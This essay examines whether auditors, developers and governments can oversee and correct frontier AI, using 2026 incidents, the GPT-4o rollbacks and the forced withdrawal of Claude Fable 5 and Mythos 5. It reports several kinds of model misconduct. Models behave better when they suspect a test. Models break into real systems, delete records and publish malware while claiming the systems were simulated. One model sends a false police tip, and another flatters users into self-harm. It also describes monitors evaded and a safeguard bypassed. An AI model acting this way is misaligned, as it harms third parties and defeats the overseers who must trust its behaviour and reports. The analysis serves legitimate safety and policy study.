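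In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked people who had done such work about the idea. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

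Chiodo also objects that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. Amodei's proposal says the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, still expects redaction to be a political and commercial decision. Some redaction is unavoidable, since publishing details of an unfixed security flaw would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a shortened one to everyone else. A regulator with the full text could at least check whether the company had removed more than it needed to.

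Audit findings also go out of date quickly. If a company changes its system every two weeks and an audit takes six, the report describes a version three updates old by the time it is published. Most current assessments are done only once, and companies often update a system without inviting the evaluators back. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They would have auditors review slow-moving matters such as safety culture periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated tools to monitor the model's public behaviour continuously. This would reduce how long people rely on an outdated finding, though it would not help much with a use that nobody had thought to monitor.

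Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, so an evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get the next contract. Audits paid for by the company under review can still be reliable. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, charges manufacturers to certify their products, and the arrangement works as long as people avoid products without a trusted mark. A laboratory that certified dangerous products would soon lose that trust and, with it, its business. Buyers of AI cannot judge an evaluator's record as easily, because a missed fault may stay hidden for years or forever.

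To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, which make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and for exploring other ways to pay for audits.

None of this addresses Chiodo's worry about Amodei's plan, which is friendship. Auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks may befriend its staff and find them hard to criticise. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo's two demands conflict here, since an auditor who spends months talking to staff will learn more but also grow closer to them. Rotating auditors regularly could limit this closeness, but each new auditor would need time to learn how the company works.

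Rotation would also require more auditors, and there are already too few. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody on it can judge that role's work. An audit organisation has to recruit many of these people from the same small pool as the developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations combine their expertise or subcontract parts of an audit, and that an accreditation scheme certify people at several levels. They also warn that quality could fall if the number of auditors grows quickly.

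### Models that recognise a test

Even an auditor with full access, secure funding and plenty of colleagues would have to interpret the behaviour of a model that may detect the audit. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The average effects were small, but according to Krywko, models answered apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned recognising the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

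Anthropic had found something similar in its own Claude Opus 4.6. Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news, reported that the model reasoned about whether it was being tested and generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected it was. Anthropic called the effect "moderate" and said it did not think this was keeping the company from learning about important problems.

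A model can also behave worse when it appears to believe that its situation is simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines a case in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during a hacking exercise while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that they were simulated. Researchers safely recreated parts of the situation by giving several models a hacking task that could only be solved by going beyond the permitted targets, and counted how often each model took a severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

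In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the company is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. The 30% figure may overstate the danger in ordinary use, while a clean result may understate it if the model behaves better when tested. An auditor who sees only the test cannot tell how large either error is.

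The auditor also cannot simply rely on what the model says it believes. Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record of the original incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The experiment suggests that the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation was partly a justification for continuing.

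Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling real conversations does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both points are fair, since sampling might reveal the hospital attacks early but not before the first break-in. In early December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

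The table divides each limit on auditing into a contingent and a structural part.

| Limit | Contingent part | Structural part |
|---|---|---|
| Access on the developer's terms | A law could give auditors a right to see records and question staff | Auditors may not know what to ask for |
| Findings that expire | Continuous monitoring could reveal changes to the system | Users keep inventing uses that nobody has tested |
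| Payment by the audited company | A levy or a public fund could pay the auditors | Little, apart from friendships that form during long audits |
| Too few auditors | Training, accreditation and higher pay would attract more people | Little, although training takes years |
| Models that recognise a test | Developers could build more realistic tests and let auditors sample real use | No known method can confirm that a model behaves the same way unobserved |

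Payment and staffing are therefore mainly contingent problems. So is access, unless a company sets out to deceive its auditors. Models' ability to recognize tests looks like the most structural problem, although a research breakthrough could change that. Logs of what a model did outside tests are still useful if someone reads them.

### What Anthropic's own checks missed in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped running them that day. A week later it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

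All three incidents took place in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is normal in such tests because they measure what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

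Anthropic had found these cases by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did during a test. The search missed a group of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently. In that group they found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

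The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out the 9.2 million (about 2%) that contained signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents comprised seven test runs. If each run had left one transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. A targeted search can do much better, but only if its designers know what to look for, and the first attempt missed a case.

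A false tip to the police came to light later still. On 18 July, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 visited randomly chosen web pages and made up tasks to perform there. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, asked for information about an unsolved homicide. The model filled in the form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's account, reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

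Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October. They then found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay was in detection, since Anthropic notified the police nine days after finding the tip.

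| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | Staff gathered transcripts for METR |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model enter three organisations' systems | From April | Late July | Anthropic searched its test records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic found it in its test logs |

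Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers the police tip and other cases from tests and internal work. Claude had run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms and accessed data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. The company briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. It did not name the organisations, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check that description, though the police department's records support it in the case of the tip.

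Anthropic's understanding of the first three incidents also changed. In July the company called them closer to operational failures and said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It admitted that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make strong claims about what Claude believed. The company deserves some credit for the correction, but level 1 audits tend to rely on a company's own account, and an auditor who had relied on the July one would have repeated its mistake.

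Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and that could not be solved within the permitted targets. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models while it strengthened its defences. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training and temporarily reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new monitoring that can block a model's action in real time and alert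 a person. Outside partners must now meet set requirements before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards. After the October cases, the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Anthropic tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents, and those that block actions as they happen caught the incidents reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This failure is more worrying than the unread logs because adding more reviewers of the same kind would not necessarily fix it.

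These incidents are mixed evidence on whether institutions can correct frontier AI. They count against relying on a developer to find its own faults quickly. Anthropic had the records from the start, and as far as its account shows, the models did not try to hide what they had done, yet the company took between ten weeks and seven months to find the cases with known dates. But once it knew, it acted without being forced to. It could change its own tests within days, although that did not restore the records Opus 4.7 had deleted or recover any data that had leaked.

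The incidents are also modest evidence in favour of outside scrutiny. The company found the January incident because it was preparing material for an independent investigator. METR's initial agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who could share confidential information. This is considerably more access than an ordinary evaluator gets, but METR obtained it only after the harm and with the company's consent. The UK AI Security Institute found a separate case in its own testing. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online after researchers deliberately gave it internet access. The institute said it had found no resulting harm.

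The incidents support auditing whole companies, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, instead of only their released products. All of Anthropic's disclosed cases happened during tests or internal use, so an audit of the version sold to customers could have missed every one. The incidents also show that outside testing carries its own risks. An outside partner built the exercises that led to the break-ins, and auditors measuring dangerous abilities will often have to switch off the safeguards too.

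### Financial auditing after Enron

Financial auditing shows that independent professionals can examine a company's confidential information and reach conclusions that outsiders rely on. It also has a long record of failure. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts and collapsed in December 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

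Until 2002, American audit firms largely policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. That year, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Firms must register with the PCAOB before they can audit companies listed in the United States. The board sets auditing standards, which the commission must approve. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or revoke its registration. Listed companies and brokers pay for the board through a levy, so its budget does not depend on the firms it inspects.

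The act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Companies still pay for their own audits, but a committee of independent directors must hire the auditor, because the executives who prepare the accounts have an interest in choosing someone lenient.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with the government having the final say on its standards. They hope it could adapt as quickly as the private sector while keeping government backing for its rules. It would address some of the contingent limits, especially conflicts of interest and poor work by auditors. A developer would gain less from choosing a lenient auditor if an inspector might later re-examine the audit.

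Conflicts of interest persist in financial auditing despite the American reforms, and auditors can follow every procedure and still miss a larger problem. Many people believe that a clean audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which auditors have never promised. AI audits could easily create the same misunderstanding. A level 1 audit supports a fairly narrow conclusion about one system, but a customer who sees the word "audited" may think the model is safe.

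The comparison with financial auditing is weaker on the number of clients, because thousands of companies are listed in the United States but only a handful develop frontier models. Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet Andersen still failed to act independently. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each, so losing one would hurt it far more than losing Enron would have hurt Andersen. Banning consulting work would not change this dependence, but a levy on all developers could, if an independent body used the money to appoint and pay the auditors.

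Financial accounts are also easier to audit than AI models. Accounts mostly describe a past period, in money, under rules that accountants have refined for generations, and an auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much a client has on deposit. An AI auditor often has to judge how a model will behave in future situations, including when it thinks nobody is watching. No third party has a record of that behavior, and the standards for judging it are still at an early stage. Third parties can sometimes confirm past events. Philadelphia's police found the false tip in their own records, but only after Anthropic had told them that it existed.

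Financial auditors also deal with people who behave better under observation, and outside confirmation does not always protect them from deception. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist, although its auditor had approved earlier accounts for years. But auditors have long experience of how people commit fraud, and much less of models whose behaviour may change with the next version.

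Financial and AI audits also differ in what happens after a bad result. A listed company needs audited accounts to stay on the stock exchange, so an auditor who refuses to approve them can threaten its access to investors. A frontier developer can usually receive a critical report and keep selling its model. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and some companies have promised to have auditors in place by 31 December 2026. Brundage and colleagues also hope that insurers and government buyers will insist on audits. A better audit is more likely to find a fault, but it doesn't make the developer more likely to fix it unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer acts on the findings.

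## OpenAI's rollbacks of GPT-4o

Developers sometimes act on a fault voluntarily, and those that host their own models can choose from many measures. O'Brien and colleagues catalogued these measures in 2023, when hardly anyone had written publicly about correcting a model after release. They adapted their plan from how cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. The table applies their five kinds of correction to the hypothetical hospital case.

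| Kind of correction | What the developer can do | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block offenders, or admit only approved customers | Close the criminals' accounts |
| Limits on frequency | Cap requests per hour, or the number of users or applications | Slow down the search for weak networks |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, or restrict how far the model can act unattended | Filter out attack code |
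| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off outside tools | Disconnect network-scanning software |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power off its servers or destroy it | Take the model offline |

The plan has four stages. During preparation, the developer works out how its model might cause serious harm, decides what evidence would trigger each measure and settles who has the authority to act. It also agrees with customers on what they will use if the model goes offline. During monitoring, the developer looks for that evidence in actual use. Execution includes containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and remediation, which fixes the cause. In the follow-up, the developer tests the repaired model before restoring it, informs customers and investigates why earlier checks missed the fault.

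One of the paper's invented scenarios shows why it matters who has the authority to shut a model down. At one in the morning, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once more than 3% of responses are unsatisfactory, but approved customers retain access and keep getting strange answers. By five, the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down. The plan covers only models that the developer still controls.

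Developers have since adopted parts of the plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy of rolling back or discontinuing a model if serious misuse emerges, with full removal from the market as a last resort, but criticises the policy for not specifying what would trigger these steps. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that four vendors partly offer documented procedures for slowing access, suspending customers and retiring or shutting down models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still calls for standard playbooks on when to revoke access or roll back a model, and for exercises to test them.

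### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, or sycophantic. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

To train an update, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users may also give agreeable answers higher ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

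OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong decision. An outside auditor who checked the same results against the company's records might well have approved the update too.

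OpenAI then reversed the update within days.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April | Rolled out the update |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving |
| Sunday night | Changed the system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning to the previous version |
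| Tuesday 29 April | Completed the return, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI took about three days to find the fault and less than two to remove it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on the Tuesday.

This was close to the best case for correction. The developer was willing to act and had a good version to go back to, and the fault was easy to see because it appeared in ordinary conversations. Developers can also act without waiting for complaints. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in June 2025 after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

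After the April episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also said it would block launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that GPT-4o and seven other models disappeared as soon as a consumer's account received GPT-5, with no notice period. The models remained available through OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access them.

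OpenAI presented the change as a simplification, since GPT-5 would switch automatically between faster and slower modes. The change was not a safety measure, although the company had acknowledged the week before that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

Users protested immediately. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back for all paying users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On 15 August the company made GPT-5's personality warmer. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman admitting that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

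*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts on X from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and about 27% described emotional attachment. Lai concluded that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective demand for users' rights, though the data show only a correlation. The posts came from just 381 accounts using a protest hashtag, so they help explain why some people objected but not how many did.

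According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI first withdrew it. It remained available to paying users for about six more months. In September OpenAI tried a narrower measure that resembles a limit on uses. ChatGPT could switch to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Users protested this change too.

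On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in August 2025, 0.1% would be 700,000 people. If OpenAI's figure is a share of all users, the share was higher among paying customers, who alone could choose the model.

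This time OpenAI did not reverse the retirement. Business customers could keep GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The last two general versions in the API are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, more than 17 months after OpenAI first tried to retire the model from ChatGPT.

### How dependence limits a rollback

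In April, OpenAI had a recent version ready, and few people had got used to the faulty one. In August, the replacement was more capable, but some people had built their work or emotional lives around the old model. Wu concludes that a newer version does not necessarily replace an older one for the people who use it. Two earlier withdrawals resemble the April case. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days because it generated false information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many customers to depend on it.

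The August episode is an imperfect test because OpenAI had no urgent reason to keep GPT-4o offline. If the model had been helping people build weapons, the company might have ignored the protests.

Companies that build a model into their own software need time to compare it with its replacement and adapt their software, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data shut down with the original model. Even a narrow correction can break an application. For example, if a developer reduces the amount of text the model can process at once, every request over the new limit will fail.

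Switching to another supplier can be harder still. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) writes that a public service leaving a cloud provider may have to rewrite applications, transfer large datasets, rebuild customised models and retrain staff. Tran argues that correction requires both the authority to change course and a workable alternative. A government can order a withdrawal, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the order does not give customers a substitute.

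O'Brien and colleagues therefore want contracts to require a fallback for safety-critical uses, such as an earlier model, conventional software or human staff. They concede that customers may neglect these backups. An earlier model may also share the fault, so the developer in the hijacking scenario refuses to restore any older model until it has checked that model for the same behaviour. Human staff can take over only while they still have the skills, which Khodjaev expects them to lose as organisations hand over decisions to AI.

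Lost revenue is another obstacle. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked the August reversal to departing subscribers. Business customers may also demand refunds if their contracts guarantee availability. Competitors may keep selling models with the same fault, and if every customer moved to one of those, the developer would lose its sales without preventing any harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool such losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, if the rules prevented free-riding.

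Notice and planning reduce some of this dependence, so that part is a contingent limit. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' warning before retiring one older model and 90 days for another. Its current API policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". O'Brien and colleagues recommended similar exceptions, which let a developer withdraw a dangerous model without breaking a contract but do not help a customer who has no alternative.

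Emotional attachment is harder to plan for. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. The April update gives this some support, because users who tried the flattering version before its release seemed to like it. If OpenAI had kept that version for a year, removing it might have provoked similar protests. A developer that relies on users' approval may therefore be slowest to correct faults that they enjoy.

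The GPT-4o case only partly supports Khodjaev's argument about the closing window for correction, because dependence delayed the model's removal from ChatGPT by 190 days but did not prevent it. That delay may be tolerable when a company wants to retire a model for convenience, but it would be far too long if the model were helping criminals break into hospitals.

### Harm that remains after a rollback

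Even a quick rollback changes only the model's later responses. While the flattering update was in use, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes a line of the reply from Bloomberg: "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". A person who really had the disorder could have received similar encouragement and acted on it before OpenAI restored the old version. Others could have quit a job or ended a relationship on the model's advice in that time.

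OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Its account of the episode describes changes to testing and communication, but does not mention contacting people who had received harmful replies. A developer that keeps records of conversations could search them and warn some of those people, but it would have to read very private material.

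More dangerous information raises the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues consider containment of an incident to have failed if a user has already circulated a model's design for a new pathogen, though restricting access can still prevent the next user from obtaining such a design. For failures too fast for a rollback like OpenAI's, they recommend automatic cut-offs, like the circuit breakers that halt stock trading. In 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, $440 million in under an hour.

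## The forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company wanted to keep available, and both were offline within hours. OpenAI, by contrast, had withdrawn and restored GPT-4o by its own choice. Officials wanted more restrictions on the use of Claude this time, whereas the Pentagon had wanted fewer in its earlier dispute with Anthropic.

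Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, which the company considered better than any other at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse of that ability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work, through Project Glasswing.

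*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report based largely on unnamed officials, describes what happened next. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that there was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a government request for feedback, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions. By Friday morning the matter had reached the White House chief of staff. Over about 24 hours and several tense calls with Dario Amodei, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

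The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports a customer's later claim that the government gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, under threat of civil and criminal penalties.

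| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive raises concerns with the White House |
| Friday 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives, and Anthropic disables both models |
| Friday 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
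| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### The legal route

The government did not publish its letter, so lawyers at first had to guess at the legal basis. Bloomberg obtained the text and published it on 16 June, which confirmed most of their guesses.

The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology with military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover software and technical information as well as physical goods, so a company may need a licence to email a design to a customer abroad.

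BIS can add a restriction by proposing a rule and inviting public comment, but this takes time. It can also send an "is informed" letter to privately notify one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

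The central demand was that Anthropic apply for a licence before the export, re-export or transfer of either model to any destination or any "foreign person" (News Times, 2026, reposting Bloomberg). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not say why this was necessary.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. The first regulates military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is an odd basis for cutting off a hospital in Britain, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use. The second, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Four members of the House of Representatives wrote to ask whether the department had first completed the interagency review and public notice that they said the act requires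 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The deemed-export rule extends the controls to people in the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts citizens and lawful permanent residents but covers people on work visas, so an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on such a visa lost access along with customers in Paris or Seoul.

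### Whether using a hosted model is an export

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before this order. The order is lawful only if something controlled passes from Anthropic to a foreign person. The table lists what that could be.

| Possible export | Whom a control could reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
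| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive those answers | The letter restricted whole models |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules |

Weights fit the regulations best because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would not have affected Fable 5's customers. It would mainly have shut out foreign staff, possibly including people Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

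A more promising theory for the government is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped a foreign user build such a tool might therefore be an export. Most answers from Fable 5 would not qualify, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

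The Harvard essay calls the broadest theory, that any use of the model releases its technology, a considerable stretch. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as a release, and that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as one. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees the answer, but not the model's weights, architecture or code.

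The Commerce Department could reply that enough answers together amount to the technology. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories do this to its models. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse-engineering ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but expressly excludes the object code that computers run, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from object code. The comparison is convincing for a user who asks a few questions but weaker for a laboratory that sends millions, because distillation on that scale could give a rival much of the ability that a control on weights would protect.

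Anthropic had another possible defence, since the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation. But it would have been awkward to combine this with the argument that answering questions does not release a model, because it is hard to see how answering more questions would then publish it.

Congress has considered a bill that would settle part of the dispute. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from June, presents the bill chiefly as a way to stop foreign adversaries from renting advanced chips they are barred from buying.

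U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would cover foreign persons who access a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than its physical location. If the Commerce Secretary determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, BIS could require licences for remote access and penalise violations. If a model's weights were a controlled item, the Commerce Department would no longer have to argue that showing a user the model's answer releases the weights.

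The bill's existence is evidence against the department's reading of current law. Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) notes that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. This evidence isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has. The bill also would not have made the June order more open. The department would have to inform two congressional committees about planned regulations on remote access, but would not need their approval. The bill sets no standard for singling out a model, and a private letter to one company might not count as a regulation.

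### Two accounts of the bypassed safeguard

Both sides agree that Amazon researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was and whether Anthropic took it seriously.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, publicly made the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned reluctantly to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a senior official, who said that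 the company's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust.

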